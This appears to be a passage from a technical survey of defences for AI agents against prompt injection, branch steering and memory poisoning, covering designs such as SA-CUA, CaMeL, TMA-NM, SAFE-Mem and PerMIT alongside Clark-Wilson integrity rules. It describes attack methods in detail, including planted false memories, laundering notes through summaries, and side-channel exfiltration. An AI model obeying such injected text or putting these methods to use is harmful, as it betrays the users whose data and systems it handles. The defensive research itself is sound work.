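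Foerster and colleagues say that this design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt, the same model completed 28% of those tasks.

### Masking untrusted parts of the screen

SA-CUA, the system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (October 2026), lets the planner see part of the screen. It hides everything at first, then uncovers the elements there is reason to trust. An element is untrusted if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays.

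A language model writes a set of rules for uncovering elements in each application or type of web page. It receives the structure of the page and the length of each piece of text, but not the text itself, so a stranger's words can't influence the proposed rules. A later check uses the text but can only delete rules. While the agent works, ordinary software applies the rules to each screenshot and blocks clicks in hidden areas.

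The reader sees the whole screen. It returns answers of a fixed type, such as a date or a package name, and the planner receives a placeholder. Before the planner can read the answer or use it in a consequential action, the system has to endorse it:

1. A component that has not seen the answer works out from trusted sources what it should be.
2. Ordinary software compares the answer with this expectation.
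3. If they match, the answer becomes trusted.

Suppose the user wants a package that prints coloured text in a terminal, and a forum post recommends *termcolor*. If the planner already knows that termcolor does this, the name passes the check. The post's author can make the check fail by naming something else, but can't get another package accepted by arguing for it.

This is close to what the developer in the package example needs, but if a stranger has taken over an address that the planner remembers as genuine, the address will still match. The tests also treated GitHub as a trusted reference, even though anyone can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise have been impossible.

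The masking can go wrong in two ways. If it leaves a stranger's text visible, an attack can reach the planner and the guarantee fails. If it hides trusted text, the agent may be unable to find a button, but nothing unsafe happens. The designers therefore aimed for no errors of the dangerous kind and accepted many of the other. They compared their method with an older one called UCM, which shows everything except what it identifies as untrusted. These are the results on web pages:

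| Method | Model that wrote the rules | Untrusted free text left visible | Trusted elements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-CUA | Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| SA-CUA | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 56.3% |
| UCM | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| UCM | GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |

The zeros come from 115 captured, hand-labelled web pages, so they don't rule out errors on other pages. They also exclude items such as prices and dates, which SA-CUA can show because they are too short to contain an instruction.

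The next table compares complete agents that all use Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. Foerster and colleagues designed the CaMeL agent. In the value attacks, a stranger replaces a value the task needs, such as a colleague's address, with a false one of the same type.

| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL agent | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions: attack success | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Injected instructions: tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
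| False values: attack success | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| False values: tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| OSWorld tasks, no attack: tasks completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| UCM-B tasks, no attack: tasks completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA did much better than the CaMeL agent, but it still completed only about half as many tasks as the unprotected agent when there was no attack. Several of those tasks require the agent to act on information it can't check elsewhere. In successful runs with GPT-5.6-Luna, SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many when the system could reuse stored prompts.

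The designers also tried ten hard attacks on Anthropic's models, which had the company's usual safeguards but no masking. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Masking would not have improved Opus 5's results in this test, but ten attacks are too few to show that the model is safe.

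### Steering a fixed plan

An attacker who can't add steps to a plan may still influence which of its steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the planner has already written a branch for closing cookie notices. When the reader reports the advertisement as a cookie notice, the agent follows that branch, clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site.

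*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a dual-model agent without policies. Keeping the planner away from the screen therefore gave almost no protection against them.

COBRA, Zingrillo and colleagues' defence, sets limits on each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, a branch may contact only certain sites or fill in a form only with certain values. Software at the network boundary checks each request against the current branch's limits. In testing, COBRA stopped every attack and kept 97% of the dual-model agent's performance on harmless tasks. However, the test counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the limits, so it would miss harmful actions that the limits allowed.

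### Implicit flows and side channels

Like FIDES, CaMeL misses some implicit flows. In the package example, suppose the planner's program first sets a variable called *safe* to true. It then has the reader check whether the web page warns against the package, and sets *safe* to false if it does. The program installs the package if *safe* is still true.

CaMeL changes a variable's label only when the program assigns it a new value. A program might set a variable called *safe*, then reassign it only if an untrusted page contains a warning. If the page contains no warning, the second assignment never runs and *safe* keeps its trusted label, even though whoever wrote the page determined its value by leaving out the warning. *The LLMbda Calculus* traces this problem to work on secrecy from the 1970s.

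A *side channel* carries information through an effect of a program other than its output. CaMeL's designers demonstrated a leak through exceptions, the errors that stop a program partway. An attacker can make a program fail only if a secret has a certain value, then learn about the secret by seeing whether the later steps run. They also discuss leaks through timing, since the length of a pause can depend on a secret, though their implementation reduces this risk.

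One such leak reveals very little, but CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary loop that retries after a failure, and nothing tracks what that loop reveals. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, an attacker could use repeated attempts to extract a whole secret one bit at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues avoid this leak in multi-CaMeL by leaving out the loop, but their system still misses some implicit flows.

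These channels mostly threaten confidentiality. The greater concern for integrity is the variable that wrongly keeps its trusted label, because a policy that relies on the label will allow the installation.

### Harm through text alone

The reader's answer often goes straight to the user, and a false answer can do harm without any tool call. If the developer asks the agent what the web page recommends, the reader may report that the package is safe and give the command to install it, which the developer may then run by hand. CaMeL is not designed to prevent this kind of harm.

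In a worse example from Willison's 2023 post, the hostile text tells the reader to encode the user's private data as a meaningless string and promise the user a funny picture for pasting it into a website. The controller can block links and images that would send data out by themselves, but it can't stop the user from copying text.

PFI partly addresses this by warning the user when an answer contains untrusted data. Almost any summary of a web page does, so a user who asks for many summaries will see many warnings. A label beside the text, such as "from a stranger's web page", would interrupt the user less, but the user would still have to judge whether the text is true.

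### Which tasks suit a split agent

Separating the planner from the reader works best when the planner can list every step before the reader processes the untrusted text, and when the important values come from the user or a trusted list.

| Request | Can the planner fix the steps in advance? | What a stranger's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Send today's schedule to a named boss | Yes | The content of the email |
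| Send this month's invoices to the accounts department | Yes, if the reader answers yes or no for each file | Which files the agent sends |
| Add a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one | Yes, with one branch | Whether the meeting appears, and its details |
| Find out why the project no longer builds, and fix it | Only in part | Each step depends on the latest error message |
| Follow the instructions on a web page | No | Everything the agent does |

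Most of the tasks that CaMeL failed in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests needed a step that became apparent only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent would have added the step, but CaMeL's planner had already finished. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for different ones, and the main agent's program used that data. Fixing the plan in advance can therefore introduce mistakes even without an attack.

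Tasks in which untrusted text has to drive an action are common in programming. In the package example, the agent can't know what to search for until it has read the build server's log, or what to change until it has read about the error. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in this area. The usual answer is to ask the user for approval.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a narrower channel for coding agents. The reader turns outside documentation into a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, and the planner sees only that list. The planner therefore loses the explanations and examples, which are often the reason for reading documentation. Willison also doubts that the limit is strict enough, because an attacker could name a function "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", which refers to a command that deletes files. To make the channel safe,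 somebody would have to certify that the conversion lets no such name through, and Clark and Wilson's model has a rule that requires this kind of certification.

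## Carrying integrity labels on notes between sessions

FIDES and CaMeL label text while an agent works on a task, but the agent's notes outlast the task. In the package example, suppose the harness enforces the low-water-mark policy and lets Monday's session write notes at its own level. The session opens the web page, drops to level 1 and saves the advice in its own words. If the harness saves only the text of the note, the label is lost when the session ends. If the harness also trusts the agent's notes, the following week's session loads the note, stays at level 3 and may install the package.

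Each session obeyed the policy, but Biba's theorem doesn't apply between sessions because it assumes that an object keeps its level from one access to the next. The obvious remedy is to save the label with the note. The designer then has to decide which label to give a note when the agent had read several sources before writing it, and whether anything may raise that label later.

### How often agents store and use false memories

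*Memory poisoning* means planting false or hostile content in an agent's notes. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested a delayed form. The attacker controls one document that the assistant reads, and uses it to try to make the assistant store something false about its user, such as a preference for a brand. The attacker can't see the assistant's memory and takes no part in later conversations.

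The study paired 700 false memories with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. Of these, 500 concerned the assistant's behaviour or the user's preferences, and 200 concerned actions such as using tools. The table gives the results for models that manage their own memory. Its last column covers later agent tasks on a related topic and includes only cases where the false memory was in the context.

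| Model | Stored false memories about behaviour | Stored false memories about actions | Acted on the false memory later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Sonnet 4.6 rarely stored false memories about actions, but when such memories were in its context, it acted on them in 60% of related tasks. A model may therefore trust the notes it reads even if it is careful about what it stores.

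In agent tasks, a separate model that selected memories retrieved false memories for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated requests. A false note about a package could therefore have no effect for weeks, until the developer needs that package. Attacks succeeded at all three stages (storing, retrieving and using the false memory) in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model.

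Telling the models not to save memories from documents worked better for some than for others. With an optimised version of this instruction, the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored false memories about behaviour fell to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted to the instruction. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none, whether or not the attacker adapted.

### How a summary loses its source

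Many agents store summaries instead of the original text. A summary may drop the suspicious wording that a filter looks for and any sign that the content came from outside. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured this with six small open models. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed. These models are old, and their prompt did not ask them to keep track of sources, but many real summarisers may not be asked to either.

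Xu and colleagues' defence, PPMF, stores the source of each memory in a field that the model can't write to. Writing "the user confirmed this" in a note adds no authority unless the harness recorded a confirmation. PPMF labels each claim in a note separately instead of labelling the whole note, and gives each claim the authority of the least trusted source that supports it.

PPMF also requires more authority for riskier actions. Text from a web page is enough to justify looking something up, but a payment or password change needs the user's confirmation. In tests, PPMF allowed no unauthorised high-risk actions, provided that the harness had recorded the sources, confirmations and risks correctly.

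### False permissions without an attacker

Agents can also launder text when nobody is attacking them. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tests this with a benchmark, EAL-Bench. One model, the writer, reads a company's records of permissions, changes and unofficial remarks, and keeps a memory of them. Another model, the executor, receives only that memory and a request. A hidden ledger, run by ordinary software, determines whether the company authorised the request.

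In one case, a manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, and later restricts the permission to lunches. The purchasing system then lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer adds that category to the permission, so the executor orders refreshments that the manager never authorised.

Executors carried out 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the writer read the whole history at once and kept structured records, but 27.7% when it updated the records step by step from its previous memory. The executors followed the memory, acting on false permissions in 99.0% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues corrected the memory, an unauthorised action occurred in only 1 of 390 trials.

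Rebuilding the memory from the full history every few steps cut the average to 4.3%. That requires keeping the history, which Claude Code deletes after a set period.

A filter kept only the records whose cited sources all had the right to grant permissions. It cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate actions fell from 93.1% to 53.2% because it deleted valid permissions that also cited a colleague without that right. It also kept records that cited the right manager but got the permission wrong, which an integrity label can't detect.

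### TMA-NM: fixing authority when the agent writes

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, by Yedidel Louck, describes a defence called TMA-NM and three ways in which text can lose its untrusted origin:

- **Summarising.** The agent rewrites a web page as its own note.
- **Echoing through a trusted tool.** A stranger's text goes into a trusted tool and comes out again as the tool's result, like an outside package's message in the build server's log.
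- **Manufacturing agreement.** An attacker publishes the same advice on several pages, so that it looks like a consensus.

Louck calls a defence *malleable* if any combination of these steps can raise the authority of a text without the consent of a trusted party. Let D(x) be the authority that a defence gives to an item x, and let τ be any sequence of the three steps. The defence is non-malleable if, for every x and τ,

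D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x)

The idea comes from Cecchetti, Myers and Arden's 2017 work on *nonmalleable information flow*. In Louck's version for memory, someone who controls only untrusted data can't cause its authority to rise, and data can't serve as evidence of its own trustworthiness.

TMA-NM works as follows:

1. When an item enters the memory, the harness records its origin from the channel it came through. Messages from the user and results from trusted tools may justify an action. The agent's own notes may only inform, and outside content has no authority to justify an action.
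2. Anything derived from untrusted text is untrusted too. A tool's result inherits the lowest trust of whatever the agent passed to the tool.
3. Before a consequential action, the harness looks at the value that matters, such as the address of a package. If untrusted memory suggested that value, the action may go ahead only if two independent trusted parties confirm the value or the user approves this particular action.
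4. The harness records each decision in a log that reveals later tampering.

The user's approval covers one use of one tool with one value. If the address changes between approval and installation, the approval is void.

In the package example, the note stays untrusted however the agent words it. The agent may tell the developer about the advice, but it may install from the address only if, for example, the company's registry and the package's publisher both confirm the address, or if the developer approves the installation. The rest of the session keeps its permissions.

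### The three theorems and their limits

Louck checked the design with TLC, a program that explores every state a small model can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a threshold of two confirming parties. The security requirement was that untrusted content never authorises a consequential action unless enough trusted parties or the user have approved it. Three theorems hold for this model:

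- **Malleable checks are insufficient.** If the check relies on a note's wording, or on a record of its sources that laundering can erase, an attack exists. TLC found one with three steps: store the untrusted text, paraphrase it, and act on the paraphrase.
- **Recording the origin at writing time is necessary.** Without it, the model reaches a state that breaks the requirement.
- **TMA-NM's rule is sufficient.** The requirement holds in all 3,270 states the model can reach.

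Louck also used TLC to confirm that a stronger condition still holds after any single step from any state that satisfies it, including states the system could never reach. A separate argument by hand extends this result to any number of notes and sessions, but no computer has checked that extension.

The theorem against source records assumes that a paraphrase can erase them. A harness could avoid this by recording everything in the context whenever the model writes. Louck answers that a scheme with records that laundering can't erase would be a form of TMA-NM, not a rival to it.

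TMA-NM itself needs such records, because the harness has to determine whether a note derives from untrusted text. Nobody can yet tell reliably which passages influenced a model's output, so to be safe, the harness has to treat a note as derived from everything the model had read.

### How TMA-NM performed on its author's benchmark

Louck tested five approaches with eight models. The "direct" column covers untrusted text the attacker planted without laundering it, and the next column averages the three laundering routes.

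| Defence | Attack success, direct | Attack success, laundered | Legitimate confirmed actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage tracking | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Information-flow control within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

*Lineage tracking* records which items a note came from. It resisted manufactured agreement but failed against summarising and echoing.

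When Louck removed the origin labels from TMA-NM, attack success on a related set of tests returned to the undefended level. Without the rule for raising authority, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77% because the agent could no longer act on outside information that trusted parties had confirmed. Removing the log changed neither attack success nor task completion.

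Louck built both the benchmark and the stand-ins for the rival defences, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The stand-in for systems such as CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as trusted, so it was bound to fail. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerMIT* that this failure is weak evidence about a version of those systems that stores labels with its notes. The legitimate actions in the table also came with the confirmations that TMA-NM requires, and Louck leaves open how often two trusted parties would be available in practice.

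### MemLineage and the problem of missing links

In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), each note keeps its trust label between sessions, and cryptographic protection stops anyone from altering the label. The harness checks the lineage of a sensitive action's justification and refuses the action if the justification descends from untrusted text. In a simulated test with three workloads, MemLineage was the only configuration that stopped every attack, and it added less than a millisecond to each operation.

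Cryptography can prove that nobody changed a label, but not that the label was correct when it was assigned. According to Louck, MemLineage relies partly on a language model to work out what a note came from, and treats the note as trusted if the result is inconclusive. When Louck tested a stand-in for MemLineage that refused inconclusive notes instead, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to 0%, but every legitimate action whose source was unclear was also blocked. Attacks that echoed text through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, because those notes had a clear link to a trusted source.

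### ClawMMU: every note starts untrusted

ClawMMU, a design by Hu and colleagues, counts the model itself as an input with the lowest authority, because any text in the context may have steered what the model wrote. A derived item gets the lowest authority among its inputs, so every note the model writes starts with the lowest authority, and the design avoids having to determine what influenced it. Only the owner can raise a note's authority, either by approving the note or by giving permission in advance.

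ClawMMU is stricter here than TMA-NM, which lets a note inform the agent's work and restricts the note further only if it derives from untrusted text. ClawMMU also covers the model's own mistakes. If the model invents a package address, ClawMMU gives the address the lowest authority and refuses to install from it. Permissions given in advance, such as permission to pay the rent each month, stop working as soon as untrusted text enters the context.

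Like TMA-NM, ClawMMU checks the values passed to a tool but not the decision to call it. A hostile note might lead the agent to start the wrong build on the company's server, using a branch name that the developer supplied. None of the values in the call would come from the note, so the harness would allow it.

ClawMMU also has a rule for withdrawing trust. Suppose the developer approved the package address, and later learns that a stranger has taken it over. Deleting the web page from storage would not remove the notes and summaries that repeat its advice. ClawMMU handles them in three steps:

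1. Every stored item has a counter that starts at 0. A note records the counters of all the items it came from, directly or indirectly.
2. When the owner revokes an item, its counter goes up by one.
3. When the harness loads a note or uses it to justify an action, it compares the recorded counters with the current ones. If a current counter is higher, the harness no longer trusts the note's stored label.

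If the note recorded the web page's counter as 0 and the counter is now 1, the developer's earlier approval no longer counts. Unrelated notes keep their approvals. The harness stores the current counters separately from its backups, so restoring an old backup can't bring the approval back. According to Hu and colleagues, neither TMA-NM nor MemLineage can revoke derived notes.

Revocation can happen only after somebody notices that the address is bad, and it can't undo an earlier installation. Hu and colleagues have not yet built ClawMMU. They plan to measure how often an owner would have to approve an action, which may determine whether the system is practical to use.

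### SAFE-Mem: different labels for different uses

Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) independently tested TMA-NM in *SAFE-Mem*, using Louck's software. They used MPBench, a benchmark by other researchers, which checks whether an agent's answers rely on planted memories. MPBench also measures recall, meaning how often the agent can repeat something its user explicitly asked it to remember.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With TMA-NM | With SAFE-Mem | Recall, no defence | With TMA-NM | With SAFE-Mem |
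|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 26.7% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 75.9% | 9.6% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.8% | 2.4% | 6.2% | 79.5% | 9.6% | 85.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.9% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 71.5% | 2.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 41.1% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 78.3% | 2.0% | 83.1% |

The strict version of TMA-NM stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent could recall at most a tenth of what its users had asked it to remember. This version withheld every memory derived from outside content, and people often ask an agent to remember something in the same message as a document or web page. A looser version checked only security-relevant values and let 39.4% of attacks succeed. That figure is somewhat unfair to TMA-NM, because MPBench counts misleading answers as successful attacks and Louck claims only to protect actions. Still, the looser version offers little protection to a user who relies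 on what the agent says.

SAFE-Mem tries to avoid this choice by letting the same claim serve some purposes and not others. It sorts claims into five kinds, from weakest to strongest: a description of what a source said, a fact about someone or something, a preference, a rule, and a permission. Each claim also has an authority, the strongest kind that its source is entitled to establish. A user can establish any kind about their own affairs, but a web page can establish only a description. The level at which a claim may be used is

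level(claim) = min(kind, authority)

Before the agent answers a request, a language model given only the request selects the minimum integrity level for claims used in the answer. Ordinary software then withholds every claim below that level. Another label, the scope, records who a claim may apply to, so that one user of a shared agent can't set another user's preferences.

The note "always install the package from that address" is worded as a rule, but it came from a web page, so SAFE-Mem uses it only as a description. If the developer asks what the page recommended, the agent can answer. If the developer asks the agent to install the package, the note doesn't enter the context. The harness also refuses to install from an address that appears only in descriptions, not in the developer's request.

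SAFE-Mem stored planted memories in 57.6% of attack cases with GPT-4o-mini, but these memories reached the context of the request they targeted in only 2.8%. It kept recall high because it labels each sentence of a message separately. If the developer writes "Remember that we use the company's registry" above a pasted web page, SAFE-Mem gives the developer's authority to that sentence but not to the page.

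Li and colleagues also rewrote the attacks to exploit particular parts of the design, for example by signing a page with the user's name. Attack success rose by at most 1.4 percentage points. The deciding model reads only the user's requests, which the attacker can't write. But with GPT-4o-mini, it agreed with human labels 85.3% of the time on whether a request needed more than a description. If it wrongly decides that a description is enough, a planted note can reach the context.

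### PerMIT: approving exact values

Jiang and colleagues extend the dual-model pattern to memory that lasts between sessions. In PerMIT, a reader searches the untrusted notes, and the planner receives only a placeholder. Before the planner reads a value or passes it to a tool, a gate shows a human or model reviewer the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. If the reviewer accepts, PerMIT makes a trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

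PerMIT comes with two theorems. *Action Integrity* means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, exactly as written, for that tool. *Reasoning Integrity* concerns the planner's behaviour. Take two runs with the same user input and the same random choices but different untrusted notes. If everything the gates display and decide is the same in both runs, then

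same displays and decisions ⇒ same behaviour of the planner

Hidden notes can therefore influence the planner only through what the gate shows and what the checker decides. The proof assistant Lean has verified the core of both theorems for sessions of any length, which goes further than the bounded model behind TMA-NM. The theorems do not guarantee that the checker makes good decisions.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants a note meant to make the agent leak data later. No attack succeeded when a language model, even a small one, checked the values. Some undefended agents also resisted every attack, but one using Kimi-K2.5 and a common kind of memory failed 80% of the time. When the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, so much of the protection in this test came from keeping notes out of the planner's context.

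The checkers also rejected some harmless values. A model checking its own agent's requests rejected 3% to 14% of them, and the two small checkers rejected 5% to 34%.

PerMIT can also pool approvals. Once enough users have approved the same entry for the same tool, others may use it without checking it themselves, and a rejection can send the entry to a panel of reviewers. In a trial with communities of agents, none of 12 planted entries became exempt from individual checks. Jiang and colleagues estimate the risk at under 0.9% per attempt, but the estimate depends on assumptions about how often honest reviewers catch a bad entry.

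### Raising a note's level

Notes whose integrity labels can never be raised are safe but of limited use. The agent can report what they contain, but it can't act on a lesson it recorded in an earlier session. TMA-NM completed fewer tasks without its rule for raising authority, and its strict version failed to retain most of what users wanted it to remember.

If a design allows a note's integrity label to be raised, attackers will target whoever can raise it. When Louck let the attacker control two independent confirming parties, 67% of attacks on TMA-NM succeeded. Li and colleagues concede that a user can be persuaded to tell the agent to remember a page's recommendation, which then gets the user's authority. In PerMIT, once the developer has approved an address for the installer, the agent may use it again without asking, even if somebody else has since taken over the address. TMA-NM would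 ask again each time, which would mean more interruptions.

SAFE-Mem's approach seems the most promising for everyday work, because most uses of a note don't require raising its integrity level. An agent can search its notes for an error message, or tell the developer what a page advised, while the note stays at level 1. This reduces the number of approvals needed, and each approval can be revocable and limited to one exact value for one tool. No system described here combines all of these features.

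Much would still depend on the developer who sees the request. Jiang and colleagues say that measuring the effort of human checking would need a separate study, and their tests used models as checkers, which don't get tired or impatient. Advice that should apply in every session may be better moved from the notes to the instruction file, where the developer's colleagues can review the change before any agent obeys it.

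## Clark and Wilson's rules applied to an instruction file

Before advice from a note can move into the instruction file, some program has to edit the file. Biba's write rule only compares the session's level with the file's, so it would allow a session at level 3 to correct one line or delete half the file. Clark and Wilson's model restricts the edits themselves.

David Clark was a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson worked on information security at the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. In their 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, they argued that businesses managing their assets usually worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy. That October, 38 specialists met in Massachusetts to test their integrity model. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989)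 contains the paper, the participants' doubts, and a reply by Clark and Wilson.

### Well-formed transactions

Clark and Wilson's main example is double-entry bookkeeping, in which every change to the accounts has two parts that must match. When a company pays a supplier by cheque, the bookkeeper makes one entry in the cash account and a matching one in accounts payable. If a clerk writes an unauthorised cheque, the entries won't match, and whoever balances the books will notice. Bookkeepers also used to write in ink and correct mistakes with new entries, so the books contained a record of every change.

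A *well-formed transaction* is a change that follows rules of this kind. The model has four components:

- A *constrained data item* (CDI) is data that only certified programs may change, such as an account balance.
- An *unconstrained data item* (UDI) is data outside the integrity controls, such as whatever a clerk types at a keyboard.
- A *transformation procedure* (TP) is a certified program that takes CDIs from one valid state to another, such as a program that posts a payment.
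- An *integrity verification procedure* (IVP) checks that all CDIs are in a valid state, as balancing the books does.

What counts as valid depends on the application. Young's *The Clark-Wilson Model* gives the example of a bank, where opening funds plus deposits minus withdrawals must equal the funds on hand at the end of the day.

In the package example, the instruction file is a CDI, and notes and web pages are UDIs. An ordinary text editor can't be a TP because it can write anything. The company would need a small editing program that makes only certain kinds of changes.

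### The nine rules

People have to apply the five certification rules, C1 to C5, because they depend on what the application is for. The system applies the four enforcement rules, E1 to E4, automatically. Certification is much harder, so Clark and Wilson tried to leave as much as possible to enforcement.

| Rule | Requirement | In the package example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | IVPs must ensure that all CDIs are valid at the time they run | A consistency check examines the instruction file |
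| C2 | Every TP must take valid CDIs to a valid state, and the certifier must list which CDIs it may change | A reviewer certifies the editing program for this file |
| C3 | The permissions in E2 must separate duties | No one person can push through a sensitive edit |
| C4 | Every TP must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct the operation | The change log records each edit, its source and who ran it |
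| C5 | A TP that takes a UDI as input must make a valid change, or none, for every possible value | The editing program handles any note safely or rejects it |
| E1 | Only certified TPs may change CDIs, and only the CDIs listed for them | The harness blocks every other way of writing to the file |
| E2 | Users may run only the TPs listed for them, on the listed CDIs | The developer may run the editing program on this project's file |
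| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a TP | The harness checks the developer's login and ignores text that claims to come from the developer |
| E4 | Only someone who may certify a TP may change its lists, and that person may not run it | The reviewer changes the permissions but does not use the editing program |

Each permission under E2 is a triple:

(user, TP, {CDIs})

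For example, the triple (developer, editing program, {instruction file, change log}) allows one person to use one program on two files. Rules C3 and E4 separate the people who may certify from those who may execute. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* traces TMA-NM's requirement for independent confirmations to this separation.

Claude Code doesn't follow E1 at present, because the model can edit CLAUDE.md. A harness that followed E1 would also have to block shell commands that write to the file.

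Some workshop participants thought the list of rules was longer than necessary. One group, for example, proposed dropping E1 because E2 already specifies the program and the data.

### Why the data stays valid

Clark and Wilson argue by induction that the data stays valid. Let V be the set of valid states, and let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the states of the data after each change:

1. An IVP confirms that s₀ is in V.
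2. Under E1, only certified TPs make changes.
3. Under C2, each TP takes any state in V to a state in V.
4. Therefore s₁ is in V, so s₂ is too, and so on up to sₙ.

C5 extends the third step to untrusted input. If f(s, u) is the state after a TP receives the input u in state s, then

for every s in V and every possible u, f(s, u) is in V

If the TP rejects the input, f(s, u) = s and nothing changes.

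Unlike Biba's proof, this argument depends on what people have established about each program. It also assumes that TPs run one at a time. If two sessions read the instruction file and each writes back an edited copy, the second copy may erase the first session's change. To prevent this, the harness would have to make one session wait for the other.

The workshop's group on assurance doubted that the induction would work beyond toy systems. If "valid" means only that the books balance, users can corrupt the accounts in any way that keeps them balanced. The group also doubted that a series of changes, each valid for the data it touches, would keep the whole system valid. It challenged Clark and Wilson to have a theorem prover check the argument for one complete system, even a trivial one.

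A narrow definition of validity avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose the instruction file is valid if its test command is on an approved list and every other line matches text the maintainers have approved. A program can check both conditions, so the induction holds, even if the maintainers have approved a foolish rule.

### Clark and Wilson's criticism of Biba

UDIs resemble data at a lower Biba level, and CDIs resemble data at a higher one. But under Biba's policies, only a security officer or a trusted program can turn low-level data into high-level data, and both work outside the rules. Clark and Wilson thought this was unrealistic because data entry, such as typing in an order or a timesheet, is the most common thing a business system does. They therefore included the upgrade in their model, and C5 sets the standard for programs that perform it.

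They also objected that Biba's model has no equivalent of E1. Its rules can restrict the instruction file to sessions at level 3, but they can't restrict those sessions to one editing program.

The two models are easier to combine than this criticism suggests. At the workshop, Theodore Lee showed that a system with Biba-style labels could enforce Clark and Wilson's rules. One working group accepted this but saw little value in making the rules fit such a system.

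The first objection is the stronger one for an agent, because almost everything useful that an agent reads comes from a lower integrity level. But moving the upgrade inside the integrity model doesn't make it easier to do safely. Somebody still has to certify the program that performs the upgrade, and whether they can depends on what input the program accepts.

### Choosing a test command from a closed list

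Suppose the instruction file has one line naming the command that runs the project's tests, and the maintainers have approved twelve possible commands. A note may propose one of them. The editing program works like this:

1. It compares the proposal with the twelve commands, character by character.
2. If one matches, the program copies that command from its own list into the test line and records the edit in the log.
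3. If none matches, the program leaves the file alone and records the rejection.

This program can meet C5. However long or hostile the note is, it can only lead the program to make one of twelve edits or reject the note. A reviewer can examine all thirteen outcomes and read the short program that chooses between them.

The note still influences the file. If one of the commands skips the slow security tests, a stranger's web page could lead the agent to propose it, and the agents of the developer's colleagues would then stop running those tests. The reviewer has to ask whether each command would be acceptable if an attacker chose it. If skipping the security tests is acceptable only in an emergency, that command shouldn't be on the list.

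The reviewer might also limit how often notes can trigger a change to the command, because changing it may be harmless once but disruptive every hour.

Clark and Wilson's rules allow a page at level 1 to influence a file at level 3 in this way because a reviewer has limited what the page can determine.

### Adding a rule in free text

Now suppose the note contains a proposed new rule for the file: "Always install the package from that address." The editing program has to accept or reject the rule, which could have been any text. About 10³⁹⁵ different strings of 200 characters can be typed with ordinary keyboard characters.

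A reviewer can certify a program that adds two numbers, even though it also accepts far more inputs than anyone could test, because arithmetic has exact rules that cover all of them. No such rules separate safe instructions from unsafe ones. Whether this sentence is safe depends on who controls the address, what else the file contains, and how a particular model will interpret it.

Narrower filters leave gaps. A program that rejects every rule containing a web address would still accept "install packages from the mirror named in the project wiki" from a note. If the program also rejected the word "install", the next note could use "fetch" instead.

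The program can always satisfy C5 by rejecting all free text from notes, because C5 allows it to make no change. Maintainers would then have to write the file's free-text rules themselves. If a person may approve the proposed sentence instead, its safety depends on that person's judgement, and the program can guarantee only that the words added to the file are the ones approved.

### Why a language model can't serve as a certified TP

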